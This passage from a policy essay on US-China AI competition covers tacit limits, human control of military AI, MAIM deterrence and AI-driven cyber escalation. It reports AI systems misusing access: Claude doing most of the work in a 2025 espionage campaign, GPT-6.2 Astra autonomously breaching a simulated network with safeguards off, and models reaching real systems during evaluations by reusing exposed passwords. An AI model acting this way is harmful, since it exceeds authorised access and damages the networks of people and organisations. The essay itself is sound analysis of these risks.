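The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A promise about any military decision is much wider than one about major operations.

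China's account was more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI security risks and always keep the technology under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

Schelling held that "it is the understanding that matters, not the instrument", so by his standard the two presidents did not need to write this down. It matters more that Bessent's own descriptions differ, because Beijing could reasonably have understood something else. A treaty to settle the wording looks unlikely soon. Trump opposed global rules on AI at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

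### Six possible limits

The table applies the tests to six limits that the two countries might adopt.

| Possible limit | Simple and qualitative? | Existing convention? | Visible when broken? | Prospects without a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No physical attack on data centres | Yes | Yes, the UN Charter's rules on force | Usually | Good |
| Human control of nuclear use | Yes | Yes, the 2024 commitment | Hardly | Fairly good |
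| Humans in military decisions | Not as Bessent described it | Only the understanding Bessent described | Hardly | Weak until the wording is clearer |
| No theft of model weights | Yes | No, since states routinely spy | Seldom | Weak |
| A cap on distillation | No | No | Seldom | Poor |
| A compute threshold | No | No shared one | Hardly | Poor |

A ban on physical attacks on data centres would be the easiest limit to reach without a treaty because the rivals already observe it. Bombing a data centre would breach the ceiling of agreed competition, so the ban would clarify an existing limit without requiring either side to give anything up. It would work less well against a cyber operation that destroyed the machines by disabling their cooling, because the damage could look like an accident. Exceptions would also weaken the ban. If it protected only civilian data centres, each side would have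 to guess which of the other's data centres served the military.

Human control of nuclear use is just as clear a limit, but an outsider can hardly tell whether a country is keeping to it, because the evidence is inside that country's command system. The limit may survive anyway, since neither president has an obvious reason to give that decision to a machine. Fischerkeller's proposed ban on operations against nuclear command networks would usefully complement it, because a government that found an intruder in those networks would know that its rival had broken the ban.

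The Shenzhen understanding has the same visibility problem, and its wording is also vague. "Major" is a matter of degree, like "significant" in the American sanctions orders. "Involved" is also loose. In the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed, Claude did most of the work, but a human was involved throughout because people approved the important steps. A rule that no strike may begin without a human order would be clearer, but still hard to check from outside.

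Theft of model weights is simple to define, since a spy either copies them or does not. But such theft is customary, and Fischerkeller and Harknett treat the theft of intellectual property as normal competition. The owner still has the original and may never notice the copying. A ban would also favour the United States, which has the strongest models. Schelling's tests allow for a limit that favours one side, but Beijing would have to see some benefit in accepting the ban. *Before parity* assumes that Chinese intelligence is already working hard to get at Mythos, a model whose release Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability. The essay argues that, if nuclear history is a guide, credible talks on control will have to wait until China has comparable models.

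A cap on distillation fails because no number stands out as the point at which a tolerable amount becomes too much. A complete ban would avoid the need for a number, but Chinese regulators defend the technique, and a breach that relied on second-hand records of conversations would be hard to detect. Either limit would also apply to companies whose conduct neither government fully controls.

A compute threshold, a ceiling on the computing power a country may use to train a model, has the same problem with numbers. It is also closer to a limit on what a country has than on what it does. Outsiders can hardly measure a training run, and better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of computing can produce. Governments can use such numbers in their own rules, as Washington did in its November chip controls, because a body like the Commerce Department can write down a definition and require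 licences. Two rivals without a shared text can do neither, so if the United States and China want a compute threshold, they will probably have to negotiate one and agree on inspections. *Before parity* proposes that when a model passes a "clearly defined capability threshold", defenders should have time to catch up before the model is used more widely. Negotiators would have to agree on that definition too.

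### What conduct adds to the talks

In Lawfare, Fischerkeller and Harknett assigned explicit bargaining to armed conflict and tacit bargaining to the competition below it. By that division, nuclear control, military decisions and attacks on data centres are matters for diplomats, while the two sides would have to settle theft and distillation mainly through their actions. The record so far roughly matches this division. The presidents have found common ground on nuclear weapons and, by Bessent's account, on military decisions, but the July talks on distillation produced no concrete commitments.

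Even where talks are suitable, each government has to back them with its conduct, because its rival learns whether a stated limit is real by watching whether it keeps to that limit. Either government could make its restraint easy to see, as American bomber crews perhaps did. It could publish its rules for human approval of strikes or let the other side observe an exercise. Schelling expected such restraint to last only as long as the other side matched it, which makes it easy to start and end.

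Talking is also useful even when it produces no agreement. Schelling thought that shared limits in war might depend less on what enemies negotiated than on the fact that they were negotiating. The incident channel could help in this way. In early September 2026 Healey and Snyder complained that rivals had few ways to warn each other that an exchange of blows was getting out of proportion. Later that month the two governments agreed to create the channel. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese network, for example, Washington could use it to tell Beijing whether anyone had ordered the intrusion.

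Fischerkeller and Harknett also expect the rivals' conduct to help diplomacy. They argue that many tacit understandings may eventually become formal agreements, and that intense competition over important interests may push rivals to negotiate. Fischerkeller's example is the Incidents at Sea agreement, which Miller and Pollard cite as a case of cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union reached it after years of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft.

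Limits set without a treaty can work only if Beijing is able to recognise American restraint. Healey and Snyder doubt that persistent engagement makes this easy. The American military might accept a Chinese intrusion as normal and hold back, while the Justice Department indicts the people responsible and other units enter Chinese infrastructure to prepare for war. China may not see these as separate matters, even if the American agencies do. Healey and Snyder suggest that it might even treat embarrassing stories about its leaders in the American media as hostile moves.

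That is an American estimate of how China interprets American conduct. Chinese commentary on the AI talks shows suspicion more directly, although it does not concern persistent engagement. Before the September summit, Asia Times reported, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the advantage in AI. They pointed to China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries and predicted tighter American controls. The November chip rule tightened controls, as they had predicted. Officials in Beijing who share the commentators' view could easily mistake American restraint for weakness or for a pause before the next restriction.

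## Whether the limits would hold

Fischerkeller and Harknett thought misreading of this kind was one way agreed competition could fail. In 2018 they described competition in cyberspace as "relatively immature", because states were still experimenting and the rules were unclear. A state might cross a line it did not know about, or an operation might do damage nobody had ordered. They thought the consequences of such a mistake would depend largely on the political context, and that the victim would be more likely to hit back deliberately in a severe crisis.

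They didn't expect every mistake to lead to escalation, even one that caused physical damage. A government that wants to avoid provoking further escalation can respond with effects that only the other side's leaders will notice, damage it can later reverse, or an operation it can intensify or scale back as the rival reacts.

### A rival that keeps losing

Fischerkeller and Harknett were more concerned about a lasting imbalance. If one state keeps gaining from the competition and the other keeps losing, power shifts between them, and the declining state may see no option except to break out, using operations equivalent to an armed attack to reverse its losses. They called such an imbalance a necessary condition for instability. Since they accepted that states can also escalate by accident, it can only be necessary for a deliberate breakout. The claim is a hypothesis, and they said the question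 needed much more study.

This is why they advised a state with a sustained lead to hold back. When it has no such lead, it should compete hard to stop its rival from building one.

Washington could easily accept this advice in 2018 because China was taking American secrets, and a more active United States would help restore the balance. The United States is ahead in AI, so the same activity would widen the gap. American policy is to widen it. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and made global dominance the aim.

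Chip controls could also weaken the limits. In a footnote, Fischerkeller and Harknett accept that a state losing power outside cyberspace may consider escalating inside it. If China fell steadily behind because it could not get chips, it could have a motive to break the limits even if nobody had intruded on its networks.

By the same reasoning, distillation may make the rivalry more stable, because it helps China keep up. Stopping distillation and tightening chip controls at the same time would close two of China's ways of catching up. This is an inference from the theory, and it doesn't oblige American companies to tolerate distillation. But it does mean that a policy can achieve its aim and still make the limits less likely to hold.

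### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that breaking out gives the weaker rival an even chance of gaining 70 or losing 30. On average, breaking out is worth 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 30 = 20. The rival compares that with what it expects from staying in the competition. If waiting a year would cut its chance of success to 30 per cent, breaking out then would be worth 0.3 × 70 − 0.7 × 30 = 0.

| Situation | Value of staying in | Value of breaking out | Better choice |
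|---|---|---|---|
| Now, with good prospects | 40 | 20 | Stay in |
| Now, with poor prospects | 10 | 20 | Break out |
| In a year, with poor prospects | 10 | 0 | Stay in |

The last row shows that a weak rival isn't always dangerous. Once its chance of success has dropped far enough, it does better by accepting a poor position. The danger comes earlier, when the rival can foresee both falls but can still act. It can expect 20 if it acts now, but at most 10 if it waits until next year. This gives it a reason to break out while its position is still fairly good, unless the extra year of competition is worth more than 10.

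The leader can respond by improving the rival's prospects inside the competition, for example by selling it more chips. It can also protect its own data centres so well that an attack would probably fail. With prospects of 10, the rival stays in once an attack's chance of success drops below 40 per cent. But protection takes time to build, and a rival that sees the work begin may attack before it is finished.

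The example assumes that the rival cares only about the average result. A cautious government would give more weight to the possible loss, which could include war with a nuclear power, and would accept worse prospects before leaving. A government that feared for its survival might gamble sooner.

### What the record shows

Fischerkeller and Harknett cite three destructive operations after which the parties went back to ordinary competition, but two are weak evidence. Their source for the 2008 pipeline explosion in Turkey is a 2014 Bloomberg article. Kurdish militants had claimed responsibility for the explosion at the time, and later reporting disputed that hackers were involved. In the German steel mill case, the public account names neither the mill nor the attacker, so it is unclear whether two rival states were involved.

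Stuxnet is better evidence. Analysts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, and Iran's response didn't lead to a wider war. However, Fischerkeller and Harknett suggest that Stuxnet may be a case of a state escalating in cyberspace because it was losing power elsewhere. If so, the stronger side escalated because it feared what its rival was about to gain, and a leading state that expects to lose its advantage may be as dangerous as one that has already fallen behind.

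In September 2026 Healey and Snyder reviewed the eight years since Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement. They found no obvious reduction in adversaries' attacks, and they think the consequences of cyber campaigns keep getting worse even though defenders have made attacks harder. American commanders tell Congress about dozens of operations but cannot point to an adversary that has backed down. Healey and Snyder complain that under the theory, the only response to continued attacks is to do more of the same. Healey had asked in 2018 for criteria and a timetable for judging the strategy.

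This evidence counts more against persistent engagement than against agreed competition, which predicts a great deal of hostile activity below the ceiling. Cyber Command expected persistent engagement to make many adversaries spend more on defence and attack less, which has not visibly happened.

Healey and Snyder's other explanation for the calm, that great powers have avoided fighting one another by any means, is a more direct challenge. They add that cyber operations might let states release tension without war, as some historians say colonial rivalry did in the decades before 1914. That outlet worked for a time and then failed. Healey and Snyder expect cyberspace to become less stable too as crises multiply.

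Fischerkeller and Harknett do not appear to have published a reply. In a 2019 answer to earlier critics, they said it was "not luck" that cyber operations had not led to war, because states had chosen to compete in this way. But they also credited American military strength, so they partly share Healey and Snyder's view.

The two explanations would be easiest to tell apart when relations between great powers are at their worst, but there is little evidence from such periods. Gambrill and Schroeder (2022), in *Assumptions and hypotheticals*, asked several specialists whether cyber operations cause escalation. Erica Lonergan said that war games, statistics, surveys and case studies had found little sign of it. Fischerkeller agreed about day-to-day competition but said there was no evidence from military crises, when he thought the risk of unintended escalation would rise. So years of restraint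 in ordinary times do not show how Washington and Beijing would interpret an intrusion into an AI laboratory during a confrontation over Taiwan.

### Balanced competition or competition for dominance

Whether limits last also depends on what the rivals want. Healey and Snyder distinguish two kinds of limited competition. In one, balanced competition, neither side seeks overall dominance, and each tries to gain as much as it can within permanent bounds. Their example is legal trade between democracies. In this kind of competition, each side's own prudence may be enough to maintain the limits.

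In a competition for dominance, each side still shows some restraint but hopes to shift the balance of power decisively and then enforce its own rules. The loser would be much worse off, so the rivals are likely to take growing risks until one backs down. Agreed rules would be more valuable in such a contest, but also harder to reach.

Healey and Snyder use history to show how differently limited contests can end. Britain forced France to back down over Fashoda in 1898, and both Britain's gain and France's loss were limited. But the crises between the great powers from 1905 to 1914 ended in world war. Healey and Snyder think cyber persistence theory leans towards balanced competition, while American leaders increasingly talk of dominance. A senior Pentagon official said in 2026 that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain". Lin had already objected in *Responding to Fischerkeller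 on Initiative Persistence* (2021) that Washington had not reconciled its approach with a willingness to accept similar Chinese efforts.

American aims make the AI rivalry look more like a competition for dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a US congressional commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They say the project's goal would be a strategic monopoly. If the winner could gain control over everyone else, a rival would have little reason to accept second place.

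Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the leader would get far enough ahead for such a victory. They put China only about six months behind in early 2025, and noted that it could steal models to keep up. If the gap stays that small, the rivalry could remain balanced whatever the two governments say they want. Each government's beliefs about the gap will matter at least as much as its true size, since a state may break the limits over a lead that it only expects.

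### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on threats to keep the rivalry stable. They call their model Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that built superintelligence first might dominate its rivals or lose control of the system, and either would threaten the rivals' survival. They would therefore sabotage the project before it was complete. Because every state can expect this, the threat should deter them all from trying to race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation between the AI powers.

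"Superintelligence Strategy", which proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), sets out a ladder that begins with spying and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. The lower steps would mostly fall within agreed competition, but the upper ones would exceed its limits. MAIM works by threatening those upper steps, so it belongs with deterrence and brinkmanship in Kahn's class of strategies that use the threat of escalation.

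The two models also imply different policies for governments. Under agreed competition, a state should act all the time and seldom threaten, whereas under MAIM it should make its threats clear and hope not to carry out the worst of them. Hendrycks and colleagues want the powers to explain their escalation ladders to each other, build large data centres away from cities, leave them unfortified, and eventually allow inspections. The data centres should stay exposed because a rival that expects to lose its chance of stopping a project has a reason to strike early, as the invented numbers above illustrate.

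Critics doubt that the threats would work:

- **Unclear lines.** A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney ask at which step China would decide that the United States had gone too far.
- **Poor visibility.** A rival may not be able to see how capable a system is, and developers could hide or disperse their work.
- **Fear of the response.** A strike on a data centre could itself provoke retaliation. The 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, according to Wildeford and Delaney.
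- **Delay instead of defeat.** MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours halting advanced AI development, argues that sabotage would probably only slow a project down. A state that believed its survival was at stake would accept the delay and continue.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that many of these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They named one clear line, a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without human involvement, and expected such a fleet to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also thought some ambiguity was useful. They noted that American generals have never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and that nobody has brought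 down the US power grid with a cyberattack.

They also rejected the comparison with nuclear retaliation, because MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, which does not require knowing who carried out an earlier attack. They argued that even if a rival kept going, the threat would make it spend money on protection and might steer it towards less risky methods.

Their reply answers the complaint that MAIM is unlike nuclear deterrence, but it is less convincing about where the line falls. Companies are automating research gradually, so two governments could easily disagree about when people had stopped being involved. Such disagreement counts against a line under Schelling's tests for unspoken limits. Ambiguity may discourage an attack on a power grid because everyone would recognise one, but it is less useful when the forbidden act looks much like ordinary business.

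Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Fischerkeller and Harknett would call such sabotage a breakout if it were destructive. If Beijing accepted the first view and Washington the second, each would blame the other for breaking the rules.

In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed the work but did not stop it. These were games, and the essay's author calls the sample limited, but the result looks more like agreed competition than deterrence because both sides stayed in the race and fought continuously within unspoken limits.

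### What stronger AI does to the ceiling

AI is also changing how much damage a cyber operation might do. On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it has built. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Until that April, no model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

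Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took just over five hours and an estimated $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A defended company would be harder to break into, but the test still shows how quickly the skill and money needed for an intrusion are falling.

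The ceiling of agreed competition is an effect equivalent to an armed attack, so a break-in alone does not breach it. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that AI will make such effects easier to cause. They say cyberattacks have seldom been decisive in war because people can find targets, prepare operations and repeat them only so quickly. Ukraine, for example, soon recovered from the cyberattacks that accompanied Russia's invasion in 2022.

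Bahrami and colleagues compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. A six-hour power cut is a disruption that engineers can repair. If AI let an attacker cause new failures faster than engineers could fix the old ones, the power would stay off, and the result could resemble that of bombing a substation, even if no single operation caused lasting damage. A ceiling that the rivals apply to each operation separately could therefore allow a campaign as harmful as an armed attack.

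This is a forecast, and its lead authors' employers could benefit if governments accepted it. Dreadnode builds AI for offensive security, and Cisco sells protection against such attacks. But the underlying problem is already familiar. In 2022 Fischerkeller noted that some people thought NotPetya, a malicious program that spread in 2017, had done enough economic damage to equal an armed attack. A cyber defence centre linked to NATO called for an international investigation. Fischerkeller thought NATO would be more inclined to invoke its collective defence clause if a comparable attack happened during a crisis.

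So far the visible effects of AI have mostly been below the ceiling. In September 2026 software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster, more persistently and at less expense. Fischerkeller and Harknett call this competitive interaction. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

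If AI made cyberattacks much more destructive, mutual fear might help keep both countries below the ceiling. Healey and Snyder think a cyber version of mutual assured destruction has become slightly more plausible for this reason. But restraint would then depend more on threats, as it does under MAIM, and less on the steady gains that Fischerkeller and Harknett expected to keep states within agreed competition.

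AI also adds to the risk of accidents. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Fischerkeller and Harknett's advice on limiting damage depends on operators being able to adjust an operation as they learn how the other side is reacting. An AI agent that works for hours without supervision may do the damage before anyone checks on it.
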